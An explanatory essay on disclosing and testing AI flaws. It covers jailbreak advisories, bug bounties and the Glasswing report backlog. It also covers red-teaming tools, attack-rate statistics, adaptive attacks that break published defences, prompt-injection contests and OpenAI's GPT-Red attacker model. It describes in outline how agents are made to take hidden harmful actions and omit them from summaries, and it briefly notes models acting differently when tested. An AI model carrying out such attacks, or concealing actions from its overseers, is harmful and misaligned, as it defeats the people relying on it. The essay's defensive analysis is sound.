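Before chatbots became popular, the SEI considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, in a presentation titled *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021). Householder and colleagues later described the Center's first experiences in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024). Drawing on the Center's work, Sinha and colleagues say that a vulnerability in a complex AI system is unlikely to come from the model alone. More often it comes from how the model and the surrounding software depend on each other.

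Jailbreaks are the exception because they need only the model, and in 2025 the Center began publishing notes on them too. The January note, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), treats a jailbreak as a vulnerability in one product. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) followed in April and covers two techniques that worked on different products with almost the same wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of them.

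The Center followed its normal procedure, notifying most vendors on March 6 and publishing 50 days later, although X, which was responsible for the chatbot Grok, had only 17 days' notice. In its note, the Center rates the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but warns that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing or malware, and that the risk is greater because the weakness is widespread.

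DeepSeek replied that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The Center published the reply and recorded DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "not affected", though its own description lists DeepSeek among the affected services. In an ordinary case, the two sides could settle this by checking which version of the software contained the faulty code, but here they seem to agree about what the model did but not about whether that counts as a vulnerability.

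The note reports that various vendors made statements and altered their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement and does not explain what anyone changed. A pharmacy that used one of these models could not tell from the note whether its assistant was now safe.

### Flaws without a patch

Programmers can often repair an ordinary software vulnerability by changing a few lines of code. But a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set through training, and nobody can identify which of them make a jailbreak work. The developer can train the model to refuse a known attack or put a filter in front of it, but a reworded version may still get through. Sinha and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which researchers have been fooling with slightly altered pictures for over a decade, with little progress towards a fix.

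The same flaw also tends to appear in several companies' products, because developers train their models in similar ways on similar text, and thousands of other products use those models. A developer can change a hosted model for all its customers at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update, but people who have already downloaded an open model keep the old copy.

A flaw fixed in one company's models can reappear in another's. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced passages memorised from its training data, some with people's personal details. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

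Sinha and colleagues think that better coordination might have prevented this. But several of the researchers who discovered the flaw worked at Google DeepMind, so some people at Google already knew about it. Someone also had to make sure that new models were tested for it before release. A fix that blocks one request leaves the memorised passages in the model, so another request may still bring them out.

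Security professionals also live with unpatchable flaws. Spectre is a family of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and can leave traces of secret data when the prediction is wrong. Removing this feature would make computers much slower. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about where to send internet traffic. BGP's design assumes this information is accurate, so a network that sends false information, deliberately or by mistake, can divert other people's traffic. Sinha and colleagues describe BGP as too entrenched to replace. In both cases, the industry patches particular attacks where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence.

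They recommend the same approach for AI, along with designs that stay secure even when someone fools the model. The pharmacy could let its assistant propose refunds but leave the payment to an ordinary program that only sends money back to the card used for the purchase, up to a fixed limit. A hidden sentence could still fool the assistant, but the thief would get nothing. This works much less well for the jailbreak, because the harm is in the text itself. A filter on the answers would help, but it is probably another model that someone can also try to fool.

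In 2025, Sinha and colleagues saw a rare opportunity to establish secure designs for AI before insecure ones became as hard to replace as BGP, the internet's routing protocol. That opportunity may be shrinking. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol. Vendors had fixed the five flaws the firm made public, but many that it reported privately remained unfixed. Vendors can repair these flaws one at a time because they are in products that use the standard, but every new product makes the standard itself harder to change.

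### Reporting classes and instances

Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to report an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, like a CWE, and each place where it occurs as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE. In the refund case, the class is prompt injection, and the instance is that this version of the assistant pays out on instructions in an email. The vendor can fix the instance by restricting payments and then close the report. The vendor could never close a report that listed only "vulnerable to prompt injection", and might stop reading such reports.

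It is less obvious what counts as a single jailbreak. Each new wording could have its own entry, but an attacker can produce thousands of wordings in an afternoon. The Center's April note grouped jailbreaks by technique and listed the affected services. That is probably the most useful level of detail, though two people could still disagree about whether a new trick is a variation on an old one.

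The SEI's team also expects these flaws to need coordination among more parties and longer disclosure timelines, particularly in open models. The extra time is useful if developers spend it adding safeguards. But a jailbreak in plain English is easy for someone else to find by chance, so a long delay may mainly keep the information from customers who could have protected themselves.

### A separate system for AI flaws

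Other researchers want institutions designed for AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Shayne Longpre wrote with a large group of AI and security researchers, proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI developers with legal protection for people who report flaws in good faith, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. Majumdar and colleagues explain that organisations would subscribe to the centre's reports by tag. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its own models, and a government agency to all flaws that affect cybersecurity.

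Sinha and colleagues, who would rather expand the existing system than build another beside it, treat this as the rival view, partly because its supporters think AI differs in kind from other software. But the two camps overlap. Lauren McIlvenny, technical director of threat analysis at the SEI, co-wrote the 2025 proposal. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets also support the proposal while arguing that AI could adapt security's methods of managing vulnerabilities. They work for a company that sells such services, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

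*FLARE-AI* provides the best evidence that the present arrangements work badly. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic had, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but to identify the system, most asked only for the model's name. The developer also needed to know the version and whether the person had reached it through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

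Reporting an AI flaw can also create a legal problem that reporting a software bug rarely does. If a tester gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children, keeping the images as evidence or sending them to the developer may be a crime. Few of the reporting channels gave any guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting website to deal with these problems. The person reporting a flaw says whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. Someone with bad intentions could use the flaws in the pharmacy's refund and jailbreak cases, while the biased advice would lead to the questions for flaws without an attacker. Reporters don't have to decide first whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The site then produces a report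 in a standard format that they can send to several developers and coordinators at once.

One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the Center will review reports from the site, look for the same weakness in other vendors' products, and issue CVE numbers and public notes where it thinks they are justified. In practice, the two proposals have partly merged, since AI researchers have a new way to report flaws and an established institution will handle some of the reports. It is too early to tell whether this leads to more repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that for future research.

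### Flaw reports at DEF CON and in bug bounties

AI Village had already tried formal flaw reports at DEF CON in August 2024, a year after its first contest there. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes the event. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme judged their reports and paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. They had to show that the model behaved differently from what a reader of its documentation would expect, so a single bad answer was not enough. This is close to the scheme that Cattell and colleagues had proposed.

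Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, later argued in DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* (2025) that the public cannot properly red-team a model, because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is scattered and the evaluations in it are inadequate. The argument is strong for biased or harmful answers, which testers can judge only against that documentation. It is weaker for the stolen refund, which is clearly wrong even without a model card. The abstract of a security conference talk, RSAC's *Coordinated Disclosure for ML* (2024), similarly criticises red-teaming as "a validation step, not an accountability mechanism". A test can find a flaw without obliging anyone to respond to it.

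Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give companies a reason to define what they will accept. According to *FLARE-AI*, Google's programme distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI takes vulnerabilities through the bounty company Bugcrowd and has a separate form for harmful content. Mozilla's 0DIN accepts flaws in any company's AI system.

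Companies that divide reports this way are applying security's definition of a flaw. Someone who finds the refund attack knows where to report it, while someone who finds the biased advice may have to use a complaints form. The division is understandable, because a company that paid for every objectionable answer would get more reports than it could read. But it also means that bounties encourage people to look for flaws that resemble conventional vulnerabilities.

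### The repair backlog of 2026

Even when everyone agrees on what a flaw is and how to fix it, the process can fail because there are too many flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Most are ordinary programming errors, the kind security's disclosure system was built to handle. By November 2, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities.

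Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical review by Patrick Garrity, who works for that security data company. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives his breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries:

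| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck's figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, out of 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while VulnCheck counted only entries that the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its products. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

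VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates in the ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a flaw that Claude had already found under another entry. VulnCheck treats the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic withholds them. Flaws that others already knew about appear among the withdrawn findings, and there are far fewer of those.

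Checking causes much of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. More than 3,000 of the reported findings went to maintainers without being checked by the firms, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything.

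The maintainers then have to check the findings themselves. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

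AI red teams should expect the same trouble. A program that generates jailbreaks can produce far more reports than a developer's staff can read, and many of them will describe the same weakness in different words. The SEI's advice to separate classes from instances would help if someone grouped the reports before sending them.

Anthropic has responded to the faster discovery of flaws by giving vendors less time, whereas the SEI expects AI flaws to need more. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 its usual 90-day deadline will fall to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. The company argues that models can now help write fixes, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The new policy allows extra time for flaws that require a change to a technical standard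 or affect software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Many unpatchable AI flaws would have a good claim to a similar exception, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

For ordinary flaws, the shorter deadline works only if maintainers can keep up. Anthropic offers them free access to its models and, where it can, suggested patches. It also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. If maintainers still fall behind, a pharmacy whose website runs on one of these projects could learn about a flaw on the same day as an extortion gang and have no update to install.

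## Tools, repeated trials and what a test result shows

Security teams can usually repeat each other's findings, partly because they use the same tools. Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers, comes with hundreds of them. Metasploit provides a library of working exploits and the software to launch them. A tester who finds that the pharmacy's web server is out of date can often pick the matching attack from a list. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues at the SEI argued that AI testers had nothing comparable. They described the open-source tools for AI red-teaming as mostly research code, often not regularly maintained and unsuited to testing products at scale. They also criticized the tools because they mainly tested the model and didn't cover much of the software around it.

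### Four tools in late 2026

The complaint about maintenance no longer holds for the best-known tools, and it was already too sweeping in 2025. Microsoft (2024) had released PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in generative AI, more than a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its Inspect framework in May 2024, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. By December 2026 testers could choose from at least four free tools with an established organisation behind them:

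| Tool | Who maintains it | What it is for | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA and outside contributors | Scanning models and applications for known kinds of failure | Apache |
| PyRIT | Microsoft's AI red team and outside contributors | Automated scans, attacks that unfold over several messages, and tests led by a person | MIT |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Comparing models and attacking applications, with automatic checks when developers change their code | MIT |
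| Inspect | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | General evaluations of models and agents | MIT |

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares garak with Metasploit. Garak has more than 190 probes, which send prompts meant to cause a particular failure, and detectors, which check the replies. Each probe has tags from lists such as CWE, the catalogue of software weaknesses, so a security team can file the results with its other findings. This partly meets the SEI's request for AI tools that work with existing security tools. Garak's audience has also widened beyond researchers. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) addresses developers whose security team has asked whether anyone has tried to jailbreak their new chatbot.

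PyRIT can now test a complete application through its web interface, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*. Microsoft (2025) has also built it into Foundry, its commercial AI service. But Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT does not represent an agent's permissions or carry out the agent's actions. A tester at the pharmacy could use it to show that the assistant agrees to send a refund to a stranger, but someone would still have to check whether the payment system would allow the payment. The Alliance also noted that PyRIT had no official library of attacks, which is the main thing Metasploit offers.

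OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used the startup's tools, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). The purchase creates a conflict of interest, because customers use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Promptfoo has promised to keep supporting a range of providers, and the licence lets anyone copy the code and keep developing it without OpenAI. Companies also maintain Kali Linux and Metasploit, so commercial ownership alone doesn't make a tool less useful to the public.

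Inspect is the least specialised of the four. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, it includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations of coding, reasoning, agents' behaviour and other subjects. It can also isolate the code a model writes during a test and require approval before an agent uses a tool. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives some evidence that testers have begun to share infrastructure. Apollo, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work.

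The SEI's second complaint is still more accurate than its first. These tools mostly start from what a model receives and how it responds, so a pharmacy that ran all four would probably still need an ordinary scanner to find its out-of-date web server.

### Why one trial is not enough

An exploit for ordinary software usually works again on the same version with the same settings. Some exploits depend on timing and occasionally fail, but testers treat this as an engineering problem to fix. A language model normally generates its words partly at random, so a customer service chatbot can refuse a refund request on one try and grant it on the next, even when the message is identical.

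Suppose that a hidden instruction makes the pharmacy's assistant pay a false refund with probability *p* each time someone sends it. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The thief needs only one success, and the chance of at least one is:

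1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Small rates grow quickly under this formula:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same reasoning tells a tester how much comfort to take from a clean result. Suppose the pharmacy's testers send the instruction 300 times and the assistant never pays. The true rate may still be above zero, so they look for the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with 300 failures in a row. By convention, that is the rate at which such a run would have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

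(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1 per cent. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember.) The test can't rule out rates up to about that level, but this doesn't mean that the rate is probably 1 per cent. If it were, a thief who sent the instruction 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting paid at least once.

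The testers would need about 5,840 clean trials to show with the same confidence that a thief with 100 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. By default, garak generates five replies to each prompt. If all five are harmless, the upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt is 45 per cent. Five replies per prompt are a sensible way to scan for common failures across hundreds of prompts, but they provide very little information about any single prompt.

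Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to plan for this kind of variation by running randomised tests and tests for rare failures. They don't say how many trials are enough, and no single number would suit every system, because some systems give an attacker more attempts than others. A thief can email the pharmacy's assistant hundreds of times, but might get only one chance at a system that locks the account after a suspicious message.

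### When attempts are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong if someone puts an average into it. In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes experiments on agent hijacking, CAISI's name for prompt injection against AI agents. CAISI staff tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57 per cent on a single attempt and 80 per cent after 25 attempts at each attack.

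If every attack had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have made success almost certain. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the attacks differed in strength. If half of a tester's attacks always work and the other half never do, the average success rate is 50 per cent after one try and still 50 per cent after a thousand. For any given average, the more the attacks vary in strength, the less an attacker gains by repeating them.

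CAISI's average also didn't show how much the five tasks differed in harm. They ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. The theft seldom worked. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked and could enable many other attacks, so a defender should probably deal with it first.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect within a single model. They ran 100 harmful prompts at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The average success rate on one try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but how success was spread across the prompts changed a great deal. Two versions of a model can therefore look equally safe when each prompt is tried once but differ considerably after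 50 tries.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the formula err in the other direction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an AI attacker to use the same number of attempts on a model. The attacker either made each attempt independently or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. It succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew. A tester who puts the success rate of a first try into the formula may therefore underestimate a patient attacker.

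Dependence also affects the upper bound. If the pharmacy's 300 clean trials consist of one instruction sent 300 times, the bound of 1 per cent applies only to that instruction. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are better, but if the idea is bad, they will all fail. The testers would learn more from 30 different ideas with ten trials each, although the result would still cover only the kinds of attack they thought of.

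### Errors by automated judges

Someone has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and few teams can read thousands of replies. They usually leave the decision to a program, often another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate this judge from the ideal expert verdict that it stands in for. If the judge recognises a share *s* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, the test will on average report:

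measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If 1 per cent of attempts truly succeed, and a judge catches 90 per cent of real successes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies, the measured success rate is 2.9 per cent. That is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. Repeated trials make this worse. If a model never fails, the same judge would still report at least one success in 100 attempts about 87 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

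A judge can also miss successes. If it catches only half of them and never raises a false alarm, 300 trials with nothing flagged leave an upper bound on the success rate of about 2 per cent. Testers can estimate both kinds of error by reading a random sample of the replies, including some that the judge did not flag.

The pharmacy can avoid much of the trouble in the refund case, because an ordinary program can check whether a payment left the account. It has no such check for bad medical advice, and two pharmacists might disagree about a borderline answer.

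### Attacks designed for one defence

Security testers expect a serious opponent to attempt an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Two experiments in 2025 showed how much AI tests can miss without adaptive attacks.

The first was also part of CAISI's hijacking work. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted earlier attacks better than most models. The strongest attack from AgentDojo, a public test suite, succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from a simulated office. On tasks they had held back for testing, the best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. It also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems it wasn't designed for, so its success wasn't just the result of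 fitting it to a few examples.

In the second, broader experiment, reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. In an online competition, more than 500 human participants found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring.

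Nasr and colleagues blame the way AI researchers test defences. Many reuse a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models, and a developer can learn to block every attack on the list without stopping new ones. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how researchers tested defences a decade ago against altered images that fool classifiers. Several of them spent those years breaking such defences, so they may be quick to see the same mistake, but their results support the criticism.

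The experiment has limits as a guide to real risk. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much that would cost. A thief who hopes to steal $400 from a pharmacy won't rent a cluster of processors. The researchers also attacked each defence in isolation, while a careful company would combine several. Neither limit justifies the original claims of near-zero attack success, since those papers had not shown that their defences were expensive to break.

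### Crowds of attackers

Public competitions can provide more attackers than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, in 44 scenarios with 22 models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

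The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100 per cent. The rise is much steeper than CAISI's, probably because the collection held about 100 attacks for each behaviour, so an attacker who failed could try a different one instead of repeating the first.

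Gray Swan's next contest, in late 2025, allowed only indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is planted in text the agent reads rather than typed in directly by a user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final message. In one, the attack had to make an assistant mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

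The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, the formula gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 39 per cent chance of succeeding against Claude and near certainty against Gemini. Both figures are rough. Contestants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which an outsider seldom would. But the averages include many attempts by beginners, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. An expert criminal might do much better against Claude than the average contestant did.

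For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the contestants had been running out of attacks that worked, the rise would have slowed. The contest ended because its time was up, and there is no reason to think that the 8,648 successes were most of the attacks that would have worked.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. A team that tests a strong model with a suite built from attacks on a weak one may therefore overestimate the strong model's resistance. Fixed suites also go out of date, and Gray Swan has repeated the contest with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes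 a later three-week bounty for prompt injection against agents already in commercial use.

### One name for several rates

The competitions also show how loosely people use "attack success rate". In the spring 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.4 per cent. The organisers report an average of 12.7 per cent, apparently because they divided by sessions, and one session could contain many attempts. In the later contest, participants could try an attack and look at the reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes were 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Other studies count a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeded, which can raise the rate to 100 per cent.

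Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. First, the rates must measure the same thing, with the same kinds of attack, number of attempts and definition of success. They argue that AI papers often make comparisons that fail this condition, like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Second, the measurement must be valid, meaning that the judge and the prompts capture what the researchers mean by a safe system. They note that a test that defined failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise but would not measure safety.

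The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a bank's chatbot needs tests about banking. A rate from a general collection of jailbreaks may say little about how the chatbot would respond to a fraudster. They also note that the rate may differ from one session to the next, and suggest repeating the whole test to get a typical value.

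### Automated attackers

Developers have begun to train models to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, published in July 2026, describes one such model, built for internal use, that learns from successful attacks. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could do well by refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues, who built GPT-Red, say that training it took as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of that type.

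OpenAI tested its attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and human red-teamers in 13 per cent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind each figure, which a fair comparison would need. GPT-Red could query its target and improve an attack before submitting it, so some of the gap may come from repeated tries. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers with a single attack and did better when it could query the target.

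GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. This is closer to a security engagement than most AI tests, because the target was a working system and the attacks aimed at outcomes that would matter to the system's owner.

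OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Against one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that arrive in a user's own message, succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 39 per cent chance in 1,000. The improvement is real, but the rate measures resistance to the attacker used in training. Nasr and colleagues showed that a low success rate for familiar attacks can be a poor predictor of the rate for new ones, so the most informative test of GPT-5.6 would come from attackers who had no part in its training. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red teams.

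In one respect, GPT-Red's results may overstate what an outsider can do. During training, it sometimes had access to the target's full record of a task and the probabilities the target gave to each word. A stranger who emails the pharmacy's assistant wouldn't have access to either.

### The lesson of the tiger teams

People in computer security had a version of this argument in the 1970s. The US military wanted people with different levels of clearance to share the same computer, and it used "tiger teams", an early name for authorised attackers, to test whether this was safe. The teams kept getting in. After programmers repaired the holes, another team would find new ones.

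In 1970 a Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware of RAND reported that nobody could practically verify that a large software system was free of errors. Two years later James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force that criticised finding holes and patching them. A tiger team could prove that a system was insecure by breaking in, but if it failed, that showed only that this team had not found a way in with the skills and time it had.

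Anderson's study proposed putting the essential protection into a small part of the system, later known as a reference monitor. Every request for data would have to pass through it, no program could tamper with it, and it would be small enough for people to analyse completely. They could then argue for its security from its design, instead of relying on the failure of attacks.

Nobody can yet analyse a large language model this way, but the pharmacy can apply Anderson's idea to the separate program that sends refunds only to the card used for the purchase. An engineer can check its few hundred lines of code and show that no message to the assistant will change where the money goes. A red team can still look for a way around the program.

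Repeated trials don't remove the tiger teams' problem. An upper bound of 1 per cent holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test, and attackers have good reason to use different ones. The bound would also fail if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. A precise-looking figure such as "0.3 per cent" may even make things worse by reassuring a manager who would have doubted "we didn't get in".

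### What to put in the report

Suppose the pharmacy's red team writes 30 attacks on the refund assistant and tries each ten times. The assistant pays out three times in 300, each time in response to the same attack. That is what the pharmacy most needs to know, but a conventional security report might state only that an attack is possible, and a typical AI paper might give only the overall success rate of 1 per cent.

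That attack worked in three of ten trials, and a thief who discovered it would use it again and ignore the other 29 attacks. At a 30 per cent success rate, at least one of ten emails would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, but even a 7 per cent rate would be a serious problem for a business that answers hundreds of emails a day.

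When a system contains a model, security teams should therefore take three habits from the better AI tests: repeat each attack, give an interval with each rate, and state the attacker's effort, including the number of attempts, the time spent and what the testers knew. The same applies after a repair. A single failed attack after someone changes the assistant's instructions shows almost nothing, because the attack already failed 70 per cent of the time. The testers would need nine failures in a row to say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate had fallen below 30 per cent, and far more to say that it was close to zero.

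AI testers have more to learn from security about who should do the attacking. A fixed list of prompts, like a vulnerability scan, is useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned. But before claiming that a defence works, a developer should give skilled attackers its design and time to break it.

They also need records that other people can check. The SEI's team wants testing tools to have built-in logging and reproducibility, and some now do. Garak records the replies to every attempt and how it scored them, and Inspect saves a log of each evaluation by default. A useful record would include the exact version of the model, its instructions and temperature, the full exchange and the judge's decision. Even with this record, the model may not give the same answer again, and its developer may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone looks. But a second team could read the replies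 and decide whether the judge was right.

Publishing everything would give criminals working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks on an open model, none of which had worked on a closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data only to the British and American institutes. Security researchers also withhold details, but usually only until customers have the update that fixes the flaw. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so outsiders may have to take many of the published rates on trust for much longer.

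## Failures that involve no break-in

AI systems can do harm when nobody breaks into anything. A chatbot may encourage a customer's delusion, explain how to make a poison, or refuse to help the pharmacy's own technician. An agent may work against the company that runs it. Security teams know how to imitate the thieves who attack the pharmacy's refund assistant, but testing for these other failures takes people and measurements that most security teams don't have.

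### Harm to ordinary users

A customer with a history of psychosis might tell the pharmacy's AI assistant that his tablets are part of a plot against him. If the assistant sympathises too readily, he may stop taking them. No security alarm would go off, because he isn't attacking the system.

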